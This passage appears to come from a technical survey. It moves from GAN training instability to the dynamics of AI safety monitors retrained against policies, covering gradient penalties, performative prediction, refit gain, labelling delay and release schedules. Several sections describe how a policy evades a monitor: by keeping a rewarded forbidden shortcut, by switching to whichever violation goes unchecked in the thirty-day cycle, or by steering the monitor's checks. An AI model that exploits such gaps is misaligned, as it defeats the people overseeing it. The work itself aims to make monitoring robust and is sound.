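p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

Here p_data and p_G are the densities of real and generated samples. If the generator reproduces the data exactly, the probability is ½ everywhere and the generator's gradient is zero. So researchers know in advance where a GAN should converge, and their labels are always right because the training program knows which images it generated. When a GAN fails, the cause is often the interaction between the two learners, which makes GANs the best-studied case of a judge and a producer that train together.

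### Four kinds of failure

The first kind of instability is the rotation seen in the bilinear game. The discriminator pushes the generator towards the data, but the discriminator's slope is steepest just as the generator reaches them, so the generator overshoots.

A discriminator can also be too good. Let t be its raw score for a generated sample, with higher values meaning "more likely generated". Under the original loss, the generator's gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^t), which is 0.5 at t = 0, about 0.007 at t = 5 and about 0.00005 at t = 10, so the generator learns least when its samples are worst. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a "non-saturating" loss, whose factor, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), approaches 1 for obvious fakes. But the gradient can still vanish if small changes to a generated image hardly affect the discriminator's score. *Generative Models* (2026) recommends smoothing the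 discriminator to address this.

A discriminator that is too weak gives the generator poor guidance. According to *Weighted Support Points from Random Measures* (2025), a dominant generator may exploit the discriminator's weaknesses instead of producing better samples. Some developers adjust the balance between the two networks during training. *LiveBand* (2026), a system that generates musical accompaniment, strengthens a penalty on its discriminator when the discriminator gets too far ahead and relaxes it when the discriminator falls behind.

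In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of output, even when the real data are varied. It finds an image that fools the current discriminator and produces it repeatedly. Once the discriminator learns to reject that image, the generator may switch to another. The two-violation game had the same cycle when both players made definite choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a weak discriminator may miss mode collapse, because each image can look real even when the collection lacks variety.

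### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce a GAN to two numbers. All the real data sit at zero, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives a sample x the score φx. (A distribution concentrated at one point is called a Dirac distribution.) The generator minimises and the discriminator maximises

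f(θ, φ) = ℓ(θφ) + ℓ(0), with ℓ(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

The only rest point is θ = φ = 0. The slope of ℓ at zero is ½, so at a speed ratio τ the Jacobian there has rows (0, −½) and (τ/2, 0), and the eigenvalues are

λ = ±(i/2)√τ

The generator and discriminator circle forever, as in the bilinear game, and for any θ other than zero the discriminator has no best response to converge to. Mescheder and colleagues found that giving the two learners different speeds did not help.

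Extra discriminator steps don't bring the generator and discriminator closer to equilibrium either. With alternating updates, n discriminator steps per generator step and a shared learning rate η, the two circle the equilibrium when η√n is at most 4, and can diverge above that. At η = 0.1, that limit is 1,600 discriminator steps per generator step.

The remedy is a zero-centred gradient penalty, which charges the discriminator for having a steep score. In the Dirac-GAN the score has slope φ everywhere, so the penalty is (γ/2)φ². The monitor gains a curvature of γ, and the eigenvalues become

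λ = ½ (−τγ ± √(τ²γ² − τ))

At equal speeds, the square root is imaginary for γ below 1 and real above it.

| Penalty γ (τ = 1) | Eigenvalues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Persistent cycles |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.50i | Slowly damped oscillation |
| 0.5 | −0.25 ± 0.43i | Damped oscillation |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | Fastest smooth decay |
| 2 | −0.13 and −1.87 | Slower smooth decay |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | Very slow smooth decay |

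At other speed ratios the switch comes at γ = 1/√τ, so a discriminator that learns four times as fast as the generator needs half the penalty required at equal speeds.

### Which methods converge

Mescheder and colleagues used the Dirac-GAN to test remedies that were popular at the time. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) replaces ℓ(t) with t and caps the discriminator's slope. A best response then exists, but it jumps from one cap to the other when θ changes sign, and gradient steps cannot follow the jump. A variant, WGAN-GP, replaces the cap with a penalty that pulls the slope towards a target above zero, so the discriminator keeps pushing the generator even when the generator is exactly right. Neither method converges in general with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step, whether one or five. DRAGAN fails for a similar reason. The proofs do not settle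 whether WGAN and WGAN-GP would converge if the discriminator were kept exactly optimal or learned on a much faster timescale, and WGAN-GP has worked well in practice.

The non-saturating loss leaves the eigenvalues imaginary. Under continuous updates, the generator and discriminator converge, but their distance from equilibrium shrinks only as 1/√t, where t is now time. With simultaneous finite steps, they don't converge.

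Adding random noise to both real and generated samples does stabilize training. In the Dirac-GAN, noise of variance σ² has the same effect on the eigenvalues as a gradient penalty of σ²/2. Noise makes the two sets of samples overlap, so an overconfident discriminator incurs a large loss on the samples it misclassifies, and its loss function becomes curved.

For full-sized GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove that training converges when it starts close enough to the rest point and the penalty applies to the discriminator's gradients on either real data (R1) or generated data (R2). The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the real data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it. In their image experiments, training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse, while training with R1 was stable on all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection and on faces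 at 1024 × 1024 resolution.

Fiez and Ratliff extend the theorem to every positive speed ratio and every positive penalty. They also show that the rest point is a strict local minmax point but never a strict Nash equilibrium, because the generator's own curvature there is zero.

### Separate learning rates

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known attempt to stabilise GANs by giving each network its own learning rate. Its convergence proof applies Borkar's theorem, with local settling points in place of global ones. The proof requires the update directions to be Lipschitz, which rules out networks built from the common ReLU unit. It also requires the discriminator to settle for each fixed generator, which does not happen in the unpenalised Dirac-GAN. Heusel and colleagues suggest weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to make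 the discriminator settle and keep the parameters bounded.

"GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash ..." overstates its result. The runaway game in the previous section meets the paper's conditions, but the game's rest point is not a Nash equilibrium. The paper's argument shows that training converges to a rest point that is stable when the discriminator learns fast enough.

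To measure results, Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID), now the standard score for image generators. A pretrained image classifier converts real and generated images into features, and the FID compares the means and covariances of the two sets, with lower scores being better. In the table, DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, CelebA contains celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of objects and animals, and the LSUN images show bedrooms.

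| Network and data | Ratio of learning rates τ | FID, separate rates | FID, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA | 0.02 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, LSUN | 0.1 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 3 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Separate rates gave better scores throughout, and for DCGAN every equal-rate run on CelebA and LSUN eventually diverged. These results support tuning the two rates independently, but they don't show that a faster discriminator is better. In the DCGAN runs, the generator had the higher learning rate, by a factor of up to 50. In the WGAN-GP runs, the equal-rate version took five discriminator steps per generator step, for an effective ratio of about 5, and the separate rates lowered it to 3. Heusel and colleagues reply that learning rates don't translate directly into how much one network disturbs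 the other. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it also means the theory could not have predicted these settings.

Fiez and Ratliff later trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and CelebA with a gradient penalty and varied the speed ratio. They found that timescale separation could improve both stability and FID. The best ratio depended on the penalty, and the trade-off between ratio and penalty was similar to the one in the Dirac-GAN. They also warn against shrinking the learning rates as fast as the classical theory requires, because in practice the discriminator then settles too quickly and the generator stalls.

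The third setting that affected their scores was weight averaging. Developers keep a running average of the generator's weights,

θ̄ ← βθ̄ + (1 − β)θ

and use θ̄ to produce the final images. If the generator circles a good point, the average lies near the centre. In the unpenalised Dirac-GAN with a learning rate of 0.1, a cycle takes about 126 steps. Averaging with β = 0.99 reduces the swings to about 20% of their size, and β = 0.999 reduces them to 2%. The training loop itself keeps circling, and a long average also lags behind a generator that is still improving.

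### GANs since 2025

By the early 2020s, most image generation had moved to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue that GANs were hard to train largely because of a poor loss, and that most of the tricks developers had accumulated were unnecessary. Their network, R3GAN, combines R1 and R2 with the relativistic loss from *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018). Under this loss, the discriminator judges a generated sample against a real one, and the two networks compete over ℓ(D(fake) − D(real)), where D is the discriminator's score.

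Pairing each fake with a real sample addresses mode collapse. Under the original loss, one boundary may separate all real samples from all fakes, and the generator can succeed by moving every fake just across it. The pairing in effect puts a boundary near every real sample. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the relativistic loss alone doesn't always converge, but that adding R1 or R2 makes it converge when it starts near the rest point.

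Their test data combined handwritten digits into 1,000 equally common types. With both penalties, the relativistic loss produced all 1,000 types and the original loss produced 693. With R1 alone, training diverged under either loss, and no penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 prevented this for the relativistic loss. The theorem guarantees that R1 is enough, but only close to the rest point. Early in training, the generated samples are far from the real ones, so a penalty on real data does little to restrain the discriminator's slope on fakes, and that slope exploded in the failed runs.

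On photographs of faces, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN. It omits momentum and normalisation layers, which tend to make training fail. Its samples were about as varied as those of diffusion models, or slightly less varied. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested it on large images of many kinds.

In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) built the generator and the discriminator from transformers, the architecture behind language models, and trained them with R3GAN's loss, using approximated penalties. Larger versions diverged at learning rates that suited smaller ones, because the same rate changes a wide network's output more at each step. Dividing the learning rate by the relative width solved this. When a monitor and a policy differ greatly in size, the ratio of their learning rates is therefore a poor measure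 of their relative speed, and the change in each model's outputs per step is a better one.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found another source of instability in *Adversarial Flow Models*. Many generators can produce the same distribution of images while assigning the images to different noise inputs. The usual loss doesn't favour any of these assignments, so the generator keeps drifting. Lin and colleagues add a term that favours the assignment that keeps images closest to their noise inputs, which let them train an ordinary transformer that otherwise diverged. However, *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) notes that such models still rely on older aids, namely gradient penalties, altered discriminator inputs and occasional discriminator resets.

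*Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, May 2026) reported an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. The best earlier GAN in the paper's comparison scored 2.18, and BigGAN, a landmark of the late 2010s, scored 6.95. Diffusion models that take hundreds of steps per image do better, with scores as low as 1.13, but a GAN takes only one step. The new GAN's generator and discriminator used the same learning rate, so the nominal τ was 1.

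The generator had 960 million parameters and the discriminator 96 million. This ratio is surprising because Fiez and Ratliff prove that, when the generator matches the data exactly, a stable rest point requires a discriminator with at least half as many parameters as the generator. No image model achieves an exact match, and a GAN can evidently produce excellent images without meeting the conditions for its weights to come to rest.

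### Where a safety monitor differs

A generator gains only by fooling the discriminator, and once its samples match the data it has no reason to move. A policy usually has a task reward as well. Suppose that θ in the Dirac-GAN measures the use of a forbidden shortcut, and that the policy also earns rθ because the shortcut helps with its task. To stop the policy from moving, the monitor must now maintain a slope that offsets the reward, which for small r is φ ≈ 2r. The gradient penalty pulls this slope towards zero, and the pair comes to rest at

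θ ≈ 4γr

With r = 0.1, a penalty of γ = 1 leaves θ at about 0.44, while γ = 0.01 leaves it at about 0.004. In a GAN, the penalty removes the oscillation without moving the rest point, but here it also moves the rest point, so violations continue permanently.

The task reward also undoes the guarantee of stability at every speed ratio. Because ℓ flattens as θφ grows, the monitor's push weakens as violations increase, and near the rest point the policy has a slight tendency to run away, of strength r². The condition from the previous section, τ > −a/μ, becomes roughly

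τ > r²/γ

At r = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.01 for γ = 1 and about 1 for γ = 0.01. A faster monitor adds damping without moving the rest point, so when the policy has its own reward, speeding up the monitor is better than using a heavy penalty, within the limits set by noise and step size. For instance, at γ = 0.01 and τ = 100, deviations decay at a rate of about 0.5, but they oscillate so fast that the policy's learning rate must stay below about 0.04.

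Lin and colleagues gave a generator a second objective and found that it competed with the discriminator. The generator got stuck in poor solutions if the added term had too little weight, and ignored the data if it had too much. The right weight was hard to find because the size of the discriminator's gradient varied with its architecture, initialisation and penalty. This variation hardly matters with a single objective, since modern optimisers rescale each update. Lin and colleagues had to normalise the gradient before one weight worked across model sizes. Developers who add a monitor's score to a task reward face the same problem whenever retraining changes the scale of the scores.

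GAN training has succeeded when the discriminator can no longer tell real samples from generated ones, but a safety monitor must still recognise violations after the policy has stopped committing them. Otherwise, the policy can return to them unnoticed. A penalty that flattens the monitor's score everywhere is therefore a mistake. Smoothness among acceptable outputs is harmless, but the score must still rise as outputs approach violations.

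GANs and monitors also differ in their labels. A discriminator's labels are free and correct, while a monitor's come from people or automatic judges. If a random 10% of the labels are flipped, the monitor's learning signal near the rest point falls to 80% of its strength, which slows the monitor but leaves the rest point at zero. Systematic errors move the rest point, whatever the speed or penalty. Contradictory labels can keep the monitor and policy from settling at all. Lin and colleagues describe a discriminator design that, in effect, required each noise input to match every real image at once, which no generator can do, and training oscillated or diverged. A monitor that rejects every possible response to some request, including refusals, would also give the policy an impossible target, so the assumption that the target can be reached is worth checking for monitors too.

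Violations are also rare, whereas half the samples a discriminator sees are usually fakes. If one output in 1,000 is a violation, about 60% of random batches of 512 contain none. The monitor then has little data, and little curvature, where the policy might exploit it. The failure of R1 alone shows what can happen when nothing restrains the discriminator on one of the two kinds of sample. Developers can keep old violations in the training data, as Kirchner and colleagues did with the solutions of earlier provers. This also counters the hopping seen in mode collapse, because the monitor doesn't forget one violation while it learns the next.

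The lessons from GANs also assume that the generator receives the discriminator's full gradient, which shows how to change every pixel. A language model's output consists of separate words, so reinforcement learning usually gives it only a score for each answer. The equivalent of a vanishing gradient is then a monitor that scores all of a policy's attempts alike, as the early verifier in *RL Tango* did. The gradient penalty doesn't transfer directly, because text can't be changed by the tiny amounts needed to measure a slope, but penalties on the monitor's weights can still provide the curvature. Mode collapse remains possible in text, although *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no obvious signs of it in a pair of models whose training also penalised repetitive outputs.

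The practice of judging progress by a measure that neither learner optimises transfers unchanged from GANs to monitors and policies. Heusel and colleagues stopped training when the FID no longer fell, and in some runs it later rose again. But the measure must also be independent of the discriminator or monitor. Several GANs use a discriminator built on a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and the FID also relies on such a classifier. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this overlap lowers the FID without making the images look better to people. A team that builds its monitor and its audit tool on the same pretrained model risks the same false improvement.

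## When the monitor is updated more slowly than the policy

A GAN's discriminator learns throughout training, whereas a deployed monitor may stay unchanged for weeks. In that time users find out which requests get through, and developers may tune the policy against the monitor's scores. The policy has often fully adapted to one version of the monitor before the next is deployed. The loop can overshoot even if every refit is flawless, because each new monitor is fitted to behaviour that its deployment will then change.

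### From one version to the next

Suppose version φₙ is live. The policy settles at its best response, b(φₙ), and the developers refit the monitor to the data from that period. The next version is therefore

φₙ₊₁ = h(b(φₙ))

Near a rest point both responses are roughly linear. Let φ be the monitor's strictness and θ the violation rate, both measured as deviations from their values at the rest point. If each unit of strictness lowers θ by p, and a refit adds q units of strictness for each unit of θ, the map becomes

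φₙ₊₁ = −ρφₙ, with ρ = pq

ρ is the loop gain. The minus sign comes from the policy's reaction and the monitor's refit having opposite signs. A strict monitor leads to a quiet month, and refitting to that month's data gives a lenient monitor. With ρ = 0.5, successive deviations are 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on, so the loop settles. With ρ = 3, they are 1, −3, 9 and −27, so the deviations grow. Full retraining converges only if ρ is below 1. Collecting more data doesn't change this, because the refits in this calculation are already exact.

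Developers can instead move the monitor only a fraction s of the way towards the refit:

φₙ₊₁ = (1 − s)φₙ + s(−ρφₙ) = [1 − s(1 + ρ)]φₙ

This converges for any s between 0 and 2/(1 + ρ). The best choice is s = 1/(1 + ρ), which makes the factor zero. The possibilities for ρ = 3 are as follows.

| Fraction s | Factor per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | Divergence |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | Slower divergence |
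| 0.5 | −1 | Persistent cycle |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | Damped oscillation |
| 0.25 | 0 | Settles in one round |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | Smooth convergence |

Developers rarely know ρ, but they can estimate it by starting with a small s. Each change in φ is 1 − s(1 + ρ) times the previous change. If s is 0.1 and each change is 60% as large as the last, then 1 + ρ = 4, so ρ is 3 and the best s is 0.25. With noisy data, the estimate would need several rounds.

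In the toy system from the first section, a monitor that learns in small steps behaves differently from one that developers refit rarely but completely. In the variant whose policy settles at θ = −2φ, the monitor settles at φ = 2θ, so ρ is 4. A slow monitor that takes small steps is stable in this variant. Each full refit multiplies the deviation by −4, and partial refits converge only if they move the monitor less than 0.4 of the way to its fully refitted value.

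Partial retraining fails if the reaction and the refit have the same sign. If a strict monitor drives away harmless users, for example, violations make up a larger share of the remaining traffic, and the refit is stricter still. If each full refit multiplies the deviation by a positive number g, a partial refit that moves a fraction s of the way multiplies it by 1 + s(g − 1). When g is above 1, this factor exceeds 1 for every positive s. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example of this kind in which gradient updates diverge for every sequence of step sizes.

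### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses repeated retraining without assuming that the responses are linear. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. For example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it rates as risky, which makes a default more likely. In a monitoring loop, the predictor is the monitor, and D(φ) is the distribution of data while version φ of the monitor is live. The policy needs no separate symbol because D(φ) already includes the policy's reaction to the monitor.

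The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data react to a change of monitor:

W(D(φ), D(φ′)) ≤ ε · |φ − φ′|

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The monitor's loss has curvature of at least γ (called μ in earlier sections), and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

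If ε is below γ/β, repeated full retraining converges from any starting point to a single rest point. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that the distance remaining after n rounds is at most (εβ/γ)ⁿ times the original distance, so εβ/γ has the same role as ρ. With ε = 0.1 and β/γ = 5, each round at least halves the distance, and seven rounds bring it below 1% of the original. This takes seven months if developers retrain the monitor monthly.

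The condition is strict, but it is necessary in the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail whenever ε reaches γ/β, and *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem that converges no faster than the guaranteed rate. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail at any positive sensitivity. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the live monitor φ leads to the outcome y = εφ, and the refit minimises βyφ′ over all φ′ between −1 and 1. Any positive y sends the refit to −1 and any negative y sends it to 1, so successive versions alternate between −1 and 1 even if the data barely react to the monitor. Here too, a penalty on the monitor's weights would supply the curvature.

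These results use only the size of the reaction, not its sign. They give no guarantee at a loop gain of 3, even though partial retraining can settle there in a single round. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem for gradient steps requires a lower sensitivity than the one for full retraining. Without information about the sign, no general guarantee for partial updates could cover sensitivities above γ/β, because it would also have to cover reactions that partial updates cannot stabilize. Developers who know that violations fall when the monitor gets stricter therefore have useful information that the theory omits.

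With finite samples, the proof for full retraining requires an even stricter condition, that ε be below γ/(2β), and the monitor ends up within a small distance of the rest point instead of reaching it. The number of samples required per round grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so for text or images the bound is far too large to use for planning.

### Stable and optimal monitors

A monitor is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that appear while it is live, so retraining returns the same monitor. It is performatively optimal if no other monitor would have a lower loss on the data that would appear if that other monitor were live. Perdomo and colleagues point out that, in a strategic setting, the optimal monitor is the one in a Stackelberg equilibrium where the monitor leads. A stable monitor and the policy's reaction to it form a Nash equilibrium, because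 each is a best response to the other. Zrnic and colleagues showed that a slow monitor can lead, but operators who merely refit it to the latest data do not use this opportunity.

*Performative Prediction* gives an example in which the stable monitor and the optimal monitor differ. A feature X is 1 or −1, and the monitor predicts a yes-or-no event with probability ½ + φX. With suitable constants, the event's true probability is ½ + (0.2 + 0.2φ)X, so a more extreme prediction makes the true probability more extreme too. The stable monitor has φ = 0.25, and its predictions match the true probabilities exactly. The optimal monitor has φ = ⅓. When X = 1, it predicts 83% where the true figure is 77%, but its squared error is lower, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the exaggeration makes the event easier to predict. A safety monitor trained to minimize squared error could therefore make violations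 more predictable without making them rarer.

Stable and optimal monitors are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is small when the reaction is weak (small ε) or the curvature is strong (large γ). Otherwise, retraining can converge to the worst possible monitor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where retraining always converges.

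Repeated refitting can converge while making the monitor worse. Suppose the monitor has parameter φ and loss φ²/2 − zφ, and the data react as z = 0.75φ. Each refit minimizes the loss for the current data, which multiplies φ by 0.75, so φ approaches zero. But the loss after the data react is φ²/2 − 0.75φ² = −0.25φ², which is highest at zero, so the monitor gets worse in every round. A log of the changes between versions would show them shrinking but would not reveal the rising loss.

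### When the policy acts over many steps

In performative reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that developers retrain, and its environment, including users and any monitor, reacts to it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) presents a model in which a deployed policy can change both its rewards and the situations that follow from its actions.

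Their simplest example has two actions. If the policy chooses action a with probability x, then a earns ½ − εx and b earns ½ + εx. Always choosing b is stable and earns ½ per step. Choosing a a quarter of the time earns ½ + ε/8, because choosing a raises the reward for b. A monitor that shifts its checks towards the most frequent actions could create rewards like these, and a policy that took the monitor's reaction into account would then use some of its actions to steer the monitor.

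Repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few situations and actions. The theorem's constants are very conservative. With ten possible situations, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, the required penalty weight is about two million. If no step earns more than 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so rewards would have little effect on a policy trained with this weight.

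Environments often react gradually to a change in policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou et al., 2024) models this by making each environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. One of the paper's algorithms keeps a policy in place for several rounds before retraining, so that it trains on an environment that has nearly settled. Another also combines samples from those rounds, which reduces the number needed in each, and it converged significantly faster than the alternatives in the paper's simulations. Waiting longer to update a safety monitor similarly gives cleaner data about how the policy reacts, but it also leaves the monitor in place after the policy has found its gaps.

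All of these methods aim at stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a stable policy can be suboptimal and proposes a method that aims at the optimum instead.

The guarantees above also require the environment to change smoothly with the policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops this requirement by drawing a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. A mixture is locally stable if no small change would help on average, weighting each situation by how often the deployed policies meet it. The mixture can always be made locally stable, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√T after T rounds. Global stability, which compares the mixture with every possible policy, is harder to achieve. Mandal constructs an example in which the local gap is zero but the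 global gap stays above a fixed value for every mixture. The two gaps differ because the local test gives little weight to situations that the current policies almost never reach, even if a different policy would spend most of its time there.

### A thirty-day cycle

Abrupt reactions are easy to produce with a monitor. Suppose the monitor can check for only one of two violations, A or B, as in the two-violation game. The developers refit it every 30 days to the violations from that period, and the policy then takes three days to switch to whichever violation is unchecked.

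| Days | Monitor checks for | Policy commits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | A | Caught |
| 4–30 | A | B | Missed |
| 31–33 | B | B | Caught |
| 34–60 | B | A | Missed |

The monitor catches 10% of violations. One that chose its check at random for each output would catch 50%, with no retraining at all.

The developers' own tests would not reveal the problem. On day 30 they train a monitor to detect B, which accounts for 27 of the last 30 days. The new version catches 90% of violations when tested on that month's data, but 10% once it is live.

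More frequent refits raise the share only gradually. It reaches 20% with refits every 15 days and 43% with weekly refits, which is still below the random monitor's share.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the monitor is a single number, a prediction φ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if φ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Each refit moves φ to the latest outcome, so φ alternates between 0 and 1 for as long as retraining continues. No stable monitor exists, and refitting never produces the optimal one, φ = ½. Outcomes also jump at a threshold in practice when people act on that threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump at the score below which a school steps in to help. A guard classifier that blocks everything above a certain score creates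 a similar jump.

### Keeping old data

If the monitor has enough capacity to recognise both violations, the developers can end the thirty-day cycle by keeping old data. On day 30, they add the new examples of B to their stored examples of A instead of replacing them. The next version of the monitor checks for both, so the policy can no longer evade it by switching from one to the other. Replay buffers serve the same purpose in language-model training.

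Old data also reduce overshooting in the linear loop. Suppose the refit to a mixture of datasets is the average of the separate refits, as it is when a monitor estimates a mean under squared error. If the developers give equal weight to the last m periods, the loop converges whenever ρ is below m. At ρ = 3, four periods are enough. If they use all past data, the update becomes

φₙ₊₁ = [1 − (1 + ρ)/n]φₙ

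Refitting on all past outcomes is partial retraining with s = 1/n at the nth update. At ρ = 3, the deviations are 1, −3, 3, −1 and 0. In the single-number example, the successive versions are 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, and Farina and Perdomo confirm that they settle at ½.

Khorsandi and colleagues obtain a smaller improvement in a more general setting, where they measure sensitivity through the monitor's predictions. By averaging the last two datasets, they can guarantee convergence for gains up to about 1.155, instead of 1. Under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, no combination of old datasets can reduce the worst-case factor per round below εβ/(2γ), half the factor for full retraining.

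One simulation modeled loan applicants who change their data to avoid rejection. Training on two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in loss when applicants reacted to the model, especially in early rounds. Each additional dataset helped less, while training time and memory grew in proportion to the number of datasets.

The disadvantage of a long memory is that the monitor learns slowly. After three years of monthly refits on all data, s is 1/36, so a new kind of violation has little influence on the monitor. Developers can avoid this by balancing the data by type of violation instead of by date, as long as they can recognise the new type.

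A monitor that lacks the capacity to detect both violations, A and B, gains little from old data. Its training set contains the two in roughly equal numbers, but each version still targets only one, and the policy commits the other for 27 days. Such a monitor therefore has to randomise which violation it targets.

Farina and Perdomo prove that if the training method has no regret, a mixture that draws at random from all past versions of the monitor is performatively stable on average, however the data respond to the monitor. Regret is the monitor's total loss minus the total loss of the best single version in hindsight, and a method has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. For gradient descent on a convex loss, the mixture's distance from stability shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. When the loss has curvature, refitting on all past data achieves roughly 1/T. Finding a single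 stable monitor, rather than a mixture, can be computationally intractable once εβ/γ exceeds 1, even if one exists.

The thirty-day monitor does not meet the no-regret condition, because always checking for A would have caught half the violations over 60 days, while the alternating versions caught a tenth. A monitor that adjusts the probability of each check in small steps meets the condition. The usual no-regret guarantees also assume a convex loss, which neural monitors lack. Even a stable monitor can have a high loss, because stability only means that no single monitor would have done better on the same data.

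### Delay

Even a monitor that changes a little every day acts on old information, because collecting outputs, labelling them, training and testing all take time. Let x be the violation rate's deviation from its rest value, and suppose that a correction of strength k takes effect after a delay d:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − d)

x decays smoothly for any k when there is no delay, but with delay its behaviour depends only on the product kd. Haskovec (2020) sets out the cases in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*.

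| Product kd | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/e (0.37) | Smooth decay |
| 1/e to π/2 | Damped oscillation |
| π/2 (1.57) | Persistent cycles |
| Above π/2 | Growing oscillation |

Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives both thresholds with elementary mathematics. Trying x = e^(λt) gives

λ = −k · e^(−λd)

For smooth decay, λ must be a negative real number, say −a. The equation then becomes ad · e^(−ad) = kd. The left side is at most 1/e, reached at ad = 1, so smooth decay is impossible when kd is above 1/e. At the edge of growth, λ is purely imaginary, say iω. Matching the real parts gives cos(ωd) = 0, so ωd = π/2, and matching the imaginary parts gives ω = k. Growth therefore begins at kd = π/2.

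If new data take 14 days to affect the monitor, corrections of up to 2.6% per day give smooth decay, and corrections above 11% per day make the swings grow. Cutting the delay to one day raises both limits 14-fold. Raising the monitor's learning rate increases the correction rate k but leaves the delay d unchanged, so faster learning (a larger τ) can destabilise the loop when the problem is slow labelling.

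At the growth threshold, one full oscillation lasts four times the delay, or 56 days in this example. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives this period for the general equation, and *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) derives it for a model of root growth. As a rough test for developers, if violations rise and fall with a period of about four times the labelling and deployment delay, the delay is a likely cause.

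The spread of delays matters as well as the average. Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution with mean d, so some corrections arrive almost at once and others much later. According to Haskovec, oscillation then begins at kd = ¼, a lower value than with a fixed delay, but the swings never grow, however large kd is. The equation reduces to that of a damped spring, because the early corrections keep restraining the deviation before the late ones arrive.

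### The same average lag with a different schedule

Operators usually release monitor updates on a schedule instead of phasing them in continuously. *Same Mean Lag, Different Stability* (Omelchenko, 2026) shows that this choice alone can decide whether a loop is stable. In the model, two opposing populations each revise an intended mix of strategies and put it into use after a lag. The mix in use moves steadily towards the intended one under continuous deployment, while under scheduled deployment one side's mix stays fixed between releases and each release closes part of the gap between the mix in use and the intended one.

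The main comparison is between continuous deployment and scheduled releases, with three strategies per side, the same interaction strength and a mean lag of one time unit in both cases. Scheduled releases occur every time unit, and each closes two-thirds of the gap. A change waits half a unit on average for the next release, and the part that has to wait for later releases adds another half unit to the mean lag. From the same small disturbance, oscillations decay at a rate of 0.010 per time unit under continuous deployment and grow at 0.011 under scheduled releases. After 200 units, the disturbance has shrunk to 15% of its original size under continuous deployment and grown almost ninefold under scheduled releases.

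Continuous deployment is stable up to an interaction strength of 4 and scheduled releases up to 3.69, so the two schedules differ in stability only between those values. The comparison uses 3.85. With four releases per unit of mean lag, the stability threshold falls by only 0.5%. The largest drop Omelchenko reports is 21%, which occurs when each release closes the whole gap. The interval is then twice the mean lag, because a change that is ready at a random moment waits half an interval on average. This case is most like a monitor that its operators replace completely at every update.

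The result comes from a mathematical model, not from measurements of AI systems. Omelchenko suggests testing it in cyber defence and automated trading. The percentages would be different for other rates of learning, but it is likely to remain true that an operator who knows only the average lag cannot predict whether the loop will settle.

When deployment is continuous, fixed observation and rollout delays affect stability only through their sum. Saving a day in labelling therefore improves stability as much as saving a day in deployment, so operators can start with whichever is easier to shorten.

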